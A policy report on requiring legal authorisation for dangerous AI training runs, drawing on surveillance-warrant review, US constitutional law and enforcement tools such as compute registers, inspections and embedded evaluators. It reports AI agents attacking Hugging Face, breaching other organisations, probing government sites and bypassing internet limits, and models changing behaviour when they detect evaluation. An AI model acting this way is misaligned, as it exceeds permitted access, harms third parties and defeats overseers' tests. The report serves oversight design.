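One American law comes closer than any of these to the arrangement this report is about. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, soon after the Army sprayed nerve agent from an aircraft at a nearby testing ground. Congress responded the next year with a law whose main rule is now section 1512 of title 50 of the United States Code. It covers open-air tests of lethal chemical agents and of biological warfare agents inside the United States, moving these agents to or from military bases, and disposing of them.

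The government may not spend money on such a test until it has taken four steps:

1. The defense secretary determines that the test is necessary in the interests of national security.
2. The defense secretary gives the details to the health secretary, who can have the surgeon general and other experts review the danger to the public and recommend precautions.
3. The defense department carries out those precautions.
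4. The defense secretary notifies the leaders of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the test.

If the precautions would make the test impossible, the president can decide that national security overrides them. The test must then be as safe as practicable. The president must explain the decision to Congress as far in advance as practicable, but the fixed 30-day notice does not apply.

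This short provision combines a necessity test, a safety review and a legislative report. It also covers the government's own weapons work, which most AI proposals leave out. The health review gives some protection against a department judging its own case, because the surgeon general's colleagues do not depend on the test succeeding.

The necessity test is weak because the defense secretary heads the department that wants to run the trial and does not have to consider whether a laboratory experiment or a harmless substitute would answer the same question. Congress can object within the 30 days, but it would have to pass a law to stop the trial.

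The law's effect is hard to judge because the military stopped open-air tests of lethal agents in 1969 and is not known to have resumed them. Public anger about the sheep, President Nixon's decision that November to give up biological weapons, and later treaties all probably contributed. Having to notify Congress and justify each test may also have discouraged new proposals, but nobody has a record of tests that officials considered and dropped.

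A version for AI would need few changes. An agency head would have to determine that a training run was necessary, an independent safety authority would set the precautions, and Congress would get 30 days' notice. Legislators would have to add a requirement to rule out less dangerous alternatives, and should probably leave out the president's power to override the precautions.

### What gave review its force

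Whether a proposal goes ahead or fails when the legislature doesn't vote seems to have mattered most. Finland's Parliament stopped a reactor with an ordinary majority because the permission needed its support. Congress had majorities against arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 1986 and 2019 but failed to block them. Most arms sales would probably have gone ahead under either rule because members seldom object to them, so the rule matters in a few contested cases, and a dangerous AI programme is likely to be one of them.

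Prior approval is a much weaker check when the government controls the majority. A British minister who needed Parliament's consent for a training run would almost certainly get it. Legislators could require more than a simple majority, or the support of some opposition members, but a later Parliament could repeal that requirement with a simple majority.

Members also need enough time to find out what they are voting on. Thirty days is short for a technical subject, especially if the applicant has spent a year preparing its case. A longer review would delay a laboratory relatively little, because a large training run takes months to plan. The legislature could also start work when the laboratory applies, before officials decide. Finnish members could have done this in the two years before the 2010 decision.

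Access to secret facts is harder to arrange, as the committee in Hungary's surveillance case found. An AI laboratory will want to protect its methods, and the government its intelligence about rivals. The usual solution is a small committee whose members can read secret papers. The ControlAI draft would give the full national plans for dealing with a dangerous system to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs and peers, while the rest of Parliament would see a summary. The draft also lets the minister add a secret annex to a yearly report on international risks and share the annex with foreign governments, but it does not provide for the committee to see it.

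A committee like this can still depend on the government it is supposed to check. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019. The prime minister had to clear it for publication, an election was held in the meantime, and the public could not read it until July 2020. If a minister could delay a report on an AI programme for nine months, the laboratory might finish training before Parliament learned of any objection. The statute should let the committee tell Parliament at once that it objects, even if the reasons must stay secret.

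Secret papers are of little use to members who cannot judge them. Few legislators could assess a claim that a narrower model would take eight months longer, and the people who could assess it usually work for the laboratories or the government. Congress had its own body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, but abolished it in 1995 to save money. The Government Accountability Office now does some of that work, and its reports on pathogen research found gaps that the funding agencies had not fixed. To review AI authorisations, a legislature would need staff who could question a laboratory's engineers and run their own tests, and it would have to pay them enough to compete with the laboratories.

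Expiry dates help because a permission or power ends unless someone acts to renew it. Finland's permission for Olkiluoto 4 set a deadline for the next application. The company asked for five more years in 2014, the government refused, and the permission lapsed without Parliament having to reverse its vote. In the United States, part of the law behind the government's bulk collection of telephone records expired on 1 June 2015. Critics had been trying to change the programme for two years, and its supporters now needed a new law to restore the expired powers. The next day, Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

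An AI authorisation could expire at the end of each stage of training, so a laboratory would have to return with test results before using more computing power. The whole system of authorisations could also lapse after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, but the statute would have to keep the underlying ban in place. Otherwise, if the legislature did nothing, all the dangerous programmes would become legal at once.

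## How closely do courts and independent commissioners check a claim of necessity?

Surveillance warrants provide the best data on how independent reviewers check claims of necessity. In Britain a commissioner must agree that each warrant is necessary, and in the United States a special court reviews the government's applications. Both refuse very few requests. The reviewers may be lenient, or agencies may drop weak applications before the reviewers rule on them.

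### The British double lock

A British intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's calls or hack a phone needs two approvals. A minister must decide that the warrant is proportionate and necessary for a purpose listed in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, such as national security or preventing serious crime. The minister must also consider whether less intrusive means would do. A judicial commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, then reviews the minister's conclusions. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) calls this the "double lock". The Strasbourg court found that Hungary lacked this kind of check by a judge. For most police hacking warrants, a police chief makes the first decision instead of a minister.

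In an urgent case the agency can start with the minister's approval alone, but a commissioner must decide within three working days.

The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles a court uses in judicial review. Critics feared that this would limit them to asking whether a reasonable minister could have signed the warrant. Adrian Fulford, the first head of the commissioners, said in 2018 that such a light check would not be an independent safeguard, and that commissioners would test necessity and proportionality more closely. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because the reasons for individual decisions are secret.

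Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight were for hacking devices and three were for keeping legally privileged material. Commissioners also asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases, and approved most of these after getting more information or a revised application.

Commissioners had the power to refuse about 7,200 applications. They refused roughly one in 550 and queried about one in 80. The report's headline total of 363,656 authorisations is the wrong base for these rates, because about 95% of them were for communications data, such as records of who called whom, which do not go through the double lock. The rates leave out any warrant that a minister turned down first.

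### The American surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Its 11 federal judges sit in secret and normally hear only from the government. To approve a wiretap on someone in the United States, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

The judge checks necessity much less closely. A senior official certifies that ordinary investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. If the target is an American, the judge asks only whether that certificate is "clearly erroneous". If the target is foreign, the application only has to include the certificate.

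The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before the final one. In that time it may revise the application to meet the court's concerns, or withdraw it after learning that the court would refuse. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that of 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, the court granted 157 as they stood, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused 3 completely. But the letter also reported that the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified only eight of them.

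The court changed or refused 39% of proposed applications but only 3% of final ones, so the 3% figure alone greatly understates how often it intervened.

Canada has a version of the double lock, in which an Intelligence Commissioner decides whether a minister's conclusions are reasonable. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026) reports 14 decisions, the most in any year. The commissioner approved 13 authorisations in full. He approved the other only in part, because the minister had not explained how some otherwise unlawful acts would comply with the statute or affect institutions such as the free press.

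| Reviewer | Applications | Refused completely | Changed, queried or partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 | 93 queried |
| US surveillance court, proposed applications, 2025 | 257 | 3 | 97 |
| US surveillance court, final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025 | 250 | 0 | 8 |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, 2025 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

### Weak review or weak applications withdrawn?

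Suppose an agency has 100 possible applications and ten of them are weak. If the reviewer is strict and the agency knows it, the agency drops the ten and the reviewer approves the other 90. If the reviewer is careless, the agency submits all 100 and the reviewer approves them all. The refusal rate is zero in both cases.

The newer figures on proposed applications make it hard to defend calling the American court a rubber stamp, as critics did in 2013 when newspapers reported that it had refused only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications since 1979. But the figures don't measure how much the changes mattered, because removing a target and correcting a date can each count as one modification. An agency that expects changes may also ask for more than it needs. The British figures are weaker evidence of strict review because commissioners queried so few applications, although some discussion may take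 place before an agency applies.

Later findings of error are more informative, because they concern applications that a reviewer approved. The best-known American example is the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, for which the court approved four applications in 2016 and 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA. The department later accepted that at least two of the four applications had lacked a sufficient basis. The judges may have read the applications carefully, but nobody else involved in the proceedings had a reason to point out the omissions.

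British error counts are weaker evidence about necessity, because an error usually means that staff broke the rules for using a power. An unnecessary warrant would not appear in these counts if staff had followed its terms. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023, and the commissioner judged none of them serious. The largest group in 2024 was 113 errors by MI5, the domestic security service, in handling large sets of personal data, mostly caused by typing mistakes. For 2025, EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports four serious errors across all the public authorities the commissioner oversees.

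A recent scandal suggests that British reviewers also depend heavily on what agencies tell them. MI5 told the High Court that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man known as Agent X was its informant, but one of its officers had confirmed it to a BBC journalist. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* describes "serious and systemic failures" and also criticises MI5's answers to the commissioner's office. The government then planned tighter oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). In November 2026 the High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings, as Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026) reported. The case did not concern a warrant, but MI5 also supplies the evidence for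 warrants.

An opposing lawyer might catch some of these problems. Since 2015 the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside experts, mainly for new or significant legal questions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must list each appointment and count the times the court found an appointment inappropriate. Those figures cannot show whether opposing arguments change the court's decisions, because the court chooses unusual cases for these appointments. A fairer test would randomly assign opposing lawyers to half of the routine applications and compare the results.

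A regulator of AI development could test its reviewers more directly by sending them a few invented applications, each with a safer alternative hidden in the technical detail. It should also publish figures for both draft and final applications. But there might be only five or ten applications a year, too few for a refusal rate to mean much. Published reasons, like those for the Canadian partial approval, would be more useful.

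### Why judges defer

Judges give three main reasons for accepting a government's judgement on national security. Ministers have secret information, their officials have experience in assessing threats, and voters can remove a government that gets it wrong. In *Rehman* (2001), a British deportation case, Lord Hoffmann added that failure can have serious consequences.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American aid groups wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The government said that even this help could free resources for violence. The Court accepted the prediction by six votes to three, saying that officials trying to prevent future harm often cannot supply hard proof.

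American judges also defer on technical forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the nuclear regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation, although no such store existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption and said that judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A claim about what an AI model will be able to do once it is trained is a prediction of this kind. An application that cites a foreign rival would combine that prediction with a claim about national security.

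But later that month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the same Court overturned a decision because officials had ignored an alternative. The road safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, after concluding that the belts would do little good. It had not considered requiring airbags alone, and all nine justices agreed that this was arbitrary.

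In the invented hospital case, a court would probably accept the officials' forecast that the narrower model would cover 80% of critical systems in 12 months. It could still overturn the authorisation if they had never considered combining that model with extra security staff. Legislators could strengthen this check by requiring officials to list the alternatives they considered and explain why each would fail.

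Deference to the government on security also has limits. In November 2026 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed the existence of an order requiring Apple to be able to provide access to encrypted data. It rejected the Home Secretary's argument that doing so would damage national security. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe this as the first public confirmation of such an order against the government's wishes.

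The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had heard part of the case without Apple or the campaign groups that were also suing, while a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for them. He may have helped, but the government's claim was also unusually easy to test because much of the information was already public. A claim based on a secret forecast of a rival's progress would be harder to test because newspapers could not make the forecast public.

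Reviewers need technical advice, full access to documents and a secure budget to do more than defer. British commissioners can consult a panel of technology experts. However, a foreign secretary denied the head of their office some documents in 2023, and the office did not get them until September 2024. The home secretary, whose warrants the commissioners review, also sets the office's budget, which fell by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025–26.

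In the United States, courts may hear mostly from laboratories. A laboratory that is refused an authorisation has an obvious injury and can sue. A member of the public who objects to an authorisation would have to show a concrete personal injury, and a small risk shared by everyone probably would not count. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government would intercept their calls. If only refusals reach court, officials who want to avoid losing in court will have a reason to approve. An official advocate for the public inside the agency would help by challenging claims of necessity before any authorisation.

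### Would an American law survive?

Under the Constitution, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. If Congress forbade large training runs unless a new agency found them absolutely necessary for one of several listed aims, and made training without permission punishable by prison, a laboratory could argue that Congress had given the agency control of an industry with little guidance beyond the word "necessary".

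The laboratory would probably lose this argument. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a fund for telephone and internet services. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is an even closer precedent. In that case, the Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to temporarily ban a drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", though people who sold the drug could go to prison. An AI law that listed its permitted aims would give officials at least as much guidance, but one that let applicants choose any aim would be more vulnerable.

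An agency that tried to set up such a system without a new law would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to act because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

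### Who interprets "absolutely necessary"?

For 40 years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

For an AI law, judges would decide whether an application fails the "absolutely necessary" test if a slower alternative exists, and whether a government's own measures count as alternatives. A company could persuade a court to adopt a looser reading that the agency had rejected for years. Congress can prevent much of this by answering those questions in the statute or by expressly giving the agency power to define a term.

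After *Loper Bright*, courts can still defer to agencies on facts and forecasts. In a 2025 case about a proposed railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give substantial deference to an agency's environmental review. Courts may therefore interpret the necessity test strictly and still accept almost anything officials conclude about whether a programme meets it.

### Prison and vague words

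A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. A laboratory could argue that no engineer can know in advance whether a court will find that a training run was absolutely necessary.

The Supreme Court considered a necessity test backed by a prison penalty in *United States v. Vuitch* (1971). A law in Washington, D.C. made abortion a crime unless it was "necessary for the preservation of the mother's life or health". Milan Vuitch, a doctor charged under the law, argued that this wording was too vague. The Court disagreed, noting that doctors routinely judge whether treatment is necessary. But it also read the law as requiring prosecutors to prove that an abortion was not necessary.

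That second point should concern AI legislators because, if developers could train first and argue necessity at trial, prosecutors might have to prove that the programme was unnecessary. If the law instead required authorisation before training, the offence would be training without it, and a jury would not have to consider necessity.

A legal challenge would then most likely target the definition of what needs permission. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is clear, even if it is a poor measure of danger. The Sanders–Casar bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" are much less clear, because a developer may not discover that a model can deceive people until after training. Requiring proof that the developer knew of the danger, or recklessly ignored it, would make the provision easier to defend.

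### Is training a model speech?

The best argument against the law rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Researchers express ideas in code, and publishing a model's weights gives other people information they can study and build on. A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. If publishing weights is speech, a necessity test would make this worse by reversing the normal burden of proof, since authors do not have to prove that anyone needs their book or that a shorter one would not do.

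The government would reply that training is conduct. A laboratory runs thousands of chips to build a machine that may break into computers, and the law restricts that training because of what the machine can do, regardless of its developers' ideas. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order requiring a magazine to remove a program for unlocking DVDs, because of what the program did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld, largely on national security grounds, the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.

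Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption program. They read the appeals court as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. That reading seems to overstate the ruling, because the judges said they expressed no opinion on object code. The ruling is not binding, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

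Even if model weights are protected speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper procedures. This is plausible for a content-neutral safety rule, but a necessity test would be harder to fit into such a system because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The usual model for those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected.

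The government's case is therefore strong for a training run inside a company, weaker for publishing weights, and weakest for research papers. Mark and Scher say that classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Congress could exempt research papers, apply the necessity test only to development programmes, and write a separate safety standard for publishing weights. It could also include a clause that keeps the rest of the law, including the controls on training, in force if a court strikes down the rules on publication.

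## How would the limits of an authorisation be enforced in an AI laboratory?

Suppose the officials in the invented hospital case accept the target of 90% coverage in 12 months and authorise the programme. They then have to write limits that someone can check. An inspector can confirm some limits by counting chips, but has to rely largely on what the laboratory says for others.

| Limit | Wording in the authorisation | What an outsider can check | What depends on the laboratory's word |
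|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding flaws in the software of hospitals and power companies that have agreed to take part | Training data and records of use | What the company plans to do with the model later |
| Computing power | At most 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including fine-tuning | Number of chips and electricity used | Which job each chip was doing |
| Capabilities | Training stops if the model, working alone, can complete a security exercise that would take an expert 40 hours | Results of tests the outsider runs | Whether staff have handed over the most capable version |
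| Place | One named data centre, connected only to listed systems | The building and its network connections | Whether anyone has made a copy elsewhere |
| Duration | 12 months | The date | Whether work has really stopped |

A limit on computation is the easiest to put a number on. If a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the laboratory will perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ in 87 days. Over a full year, the same chips could perform about four times the permitted amount. Electricity bills can show that the chips were still busy in the ninth month, but an inspector needs the laboratory's own records to find out what they were doing.

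The capability limit needs a specific test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Inspectors therefore could not settle disputes over a condition such as "must not be able to escape control".

Even a specific test can miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found in joint work with OpenAI that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A model may fail the 40-hour exercise because it lacks the ability, or because it has recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

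### Registers and inspections in the British draft

ControlAI's draft bans superintelligence and doesn't provide for authorisations, but its enforcement powers would suit a system that had them. The Home Secretary could designate the largest suppliers of computing power, which would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. They would also have to send the government regular figures on their total capacity and biggest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

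These records would probably expose a laboratory that rented twice as much computing power as its authorisation allowed. They would be less useful if the laboratory owned its data centre, because the register covers people to whom a supplier "makes available" computing power, and a company could argue that it does not supply itself. An authorisation could close that gap by requiring the laboratory to keep the same records.

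The draft also provides for "challenge inspections". The minister can authorise one if a company is subject to the draft's monitoring duties, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences. Inspectors don't need a judge's warrant or have to give advance notice. They can enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, and operate and test any AI system they find.

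Inspectors can also forbid the company to watch or record their tests, except as needed to give technical help. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the company cannot easily challenge a result if it does not know how the inspectors got it. An independent expert who had seen the tests could check a disputed result for both sides.

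### Powers already in law

The European Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall the model, under *Article 93, EU AI Act*.

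The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If it hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

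But the AI Act does not cover models still in development, so the Commission would find it hard to use these powers against a training run that had exceeded its limits. It may also lack the staff to use them fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

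The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* relies on private auditors. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts fine-tuning towards that total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

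The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the final report. An official enforcing an authorisation would need the full version, because a company that had exceeded its computing limit might redact the figures showing this as a trade secret.

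The Illinois auditor also mostly checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Khan makes the same criticism of the audits that OpenAI proposes. A developer with a weak framework can pass easily. An authorisation would largely remove this problem, because officials would write the limits that the auditor checks.

From January 2027, large developers will also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate these models in Illinois. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. A full year without filing would cost a company $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply.

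California is also regulating auditors. A law enacted in September requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, unregistered people cannot sell the audits the law covers, and auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed a framework for independent safety assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Illinois's audits begin a year before California's register has to exist, so the first auditors may have no public record to check.

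### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit would be too slow for a training run that lasts 87 days. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It recommends placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

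Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. It has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

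OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. It has admitted six people from Apollo Research for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may say publicly what it could not examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this arrangement and OpenAI's agreements with three other assessors. But he says they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

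These evaluators are much better placed than a visiting inspector to notice a second, undeclared training run. However, the companies admitted them voluntarily and can decline to renew the arrangement. Some evaluators also have other business with the company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group.

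Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions about development. An authorisation could therefore require the laboratory to admit evaluators whom the regulator chooses and pays, and require those evaluators to report any breach to the regulator the same day.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who looks inside | What can follow a breach |
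|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | Not law | Government inspectors | Suspension, prosecution, destruction of the model |
| EU AI Act | In force | Commission staff or appointed experts | Fine; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Illinois audits | Enacted; begin in 2028 | Auditor hired by the company | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Six METR researchers | Publication |
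| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Voluntary four-month pilot | Six Apollo Research staff | Publication |

### When the laboratory asks for more

In month two, the laboratory may find that the model is learning more slowly than expected and ask for 15% more computing power. Officials could reasonably allow trivial changes, such as replacing faulty chips, without a new decision. But more computing power, a new tool or a new group of users can change the danger, so officials should apply the necessity test again to a request for any of these. The old limits should stay in force until officials answer.

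The laboratory will argue that refusing a request would waste the money it has already spent. The test should ignore that argument, because the public's risk from further training does not depend on past spending. Officials should also compare each request with the original authorisation, because five successive increases of 15% would double the computing limit, though each might look minor on its own.

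### How often to test the model

A margin that is safe at the start of a one-year authorisation may be gone well before the end. One common measure of AI ability is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double three times in a year, growing about eightfold.

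Suppose that the laboratory's best model can do 10-hour security tasks when officials grant the authorisation, and that this length doubles every four months. The model will reach 20 hours in month four, 40 hours in month eight and 80 hours in month twelve. If the authorisation requires the laboratory to stop at 40 hours, officials who test the model only at the end of the year will discover the breach four months late, when the model is at twice the limit.

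The laboratory can avoid exceeding the 40-hour limit between tests by testing more often and stopping training earlier. If tests are *r* months apart, the model's result in hours can grow by a factor of 2^(*r*/4) before the next test, so the laboratory must stop training as soon as a test shows more than 40/2^(*r*/4) hours.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Stop when a test shows |
|---|---|---|
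| 1 month | 1.2 times | 34 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5 hours |

With annual tests, the laboratory could not start, because its 10-hour model is already past the stopping point. Delays lower the stopping points. If officials need a month to run each test and reach a decision, the stopping point for monthly tests falls from 34 hours to 28.

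The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, about the average between 2019 and 2025, ability would grow 3.3-fold in a year. At three months, close to the rate since 2024 that METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it would grow 16-fold. These trends also describe a series of models from many developers, whereas a single training run could stall for weeks or improve suddenly.

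Scheduling tests by computation used would therefore be safer than scheduling them by date. The authorisation could require the laboratory to stop for a test after each tenth of its permitted operations, or about every nine days in this case. A quarterly review would probably come after the run had finished.

Regulators also could not yet enforce the 40-hour limit with confidence. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Until someone builds longer tests, regulators would have to choose a lower limit or refuse programmes likely to go beyond what anyone can measure.

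### How long breaches went unnoticed in 2026

Even good limits do little if nobody notices a breach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the public later that month and then acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other services, MeriTalk reports.

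Anthropic took longer to discover its breaches. The three it disclosed on 30 July occurred during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company after staff set up a test incorrectly.

Two of the companies then paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

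On 20 September another OpenAI agent exceeded its permitted internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

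Laboratories can evidently stop large training runs for weeks, which weakens any claim that a power to suspend such runs would be impractical. But the companies chose which work to stop and when to restart it, whereas the regulator would make both decisions under an authorisation.

A duty to report incidents would not have made OpenAI aware of the July attack any sooner. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, but only from when they have good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred. Under its narrow definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it injured someone, did more than $1 billion of damage, or involved the agents deceiving the company in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. An authorisation should make any breach of its limits reportable, whether or not it causes harm. Illinois lets members of the public report incidents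 too, which is useful because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does.

Employees may notice a breach before managers or the victim do. The British draft would let them report it anonymously and give them immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Retaliating against them would be a crime. The Illinois law mainly protects staff who work on safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed an unauthorised copy of a model might have to rely on the state's general whistle-blower law.

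The British draft also requires the government to reduce the fear of prosecution for companies that report their own accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions. A company could also get more lenient treatment for reporting another company's offence before investigators approached it. A laboratory that expects prosecution whatever it does has a reason to stay silent about a dangerous mistake, so there is a case for leniency even where it may look undeserved.

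### Suspension and punishment

A regulator that learns of a breach should be able to stop the programme before establishing who was at fault. Under the British draft, a suspension notice can stop an activity or the use of particular equipment, while a preservation notice forbids the company to delete evidence. Ignoring either notice could lead to up to two years in prison. The draft has no special appeal against a suspension, so the laboratory would have to seek judicial review.

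ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal for another bill, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Such an order could stop a model running in Britain, but not a copy abroad. The superintelligence draft has a similar gap, because a company commits no offence through work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. An authorisation could require the laboratory to keep the model in the country and could end if the laboratory moved it.

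For the most serious offences, the draft adds a daily fine of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover if the offence continues. People who share responsibility for an offence can also be guilty of it. But the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review the rules. A court might correct such an obvious error, but judges are cautious about doing so in criminal law, so Parliament should fix it first.

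### What happens to the trained model

Under the draft, a court that convicts someone of developing superintelligence must order the offender to forfeit the model. It must then have the model destroyed, along with relevant training data, code, hardware and backups, unless investigators need them. The order also covers derivatives, which could include a second model trained on the first one's outputs. However, a conviction may take years, and someone has to guard the model until then, because a copy preserved as useful evidence is also worth stealing.

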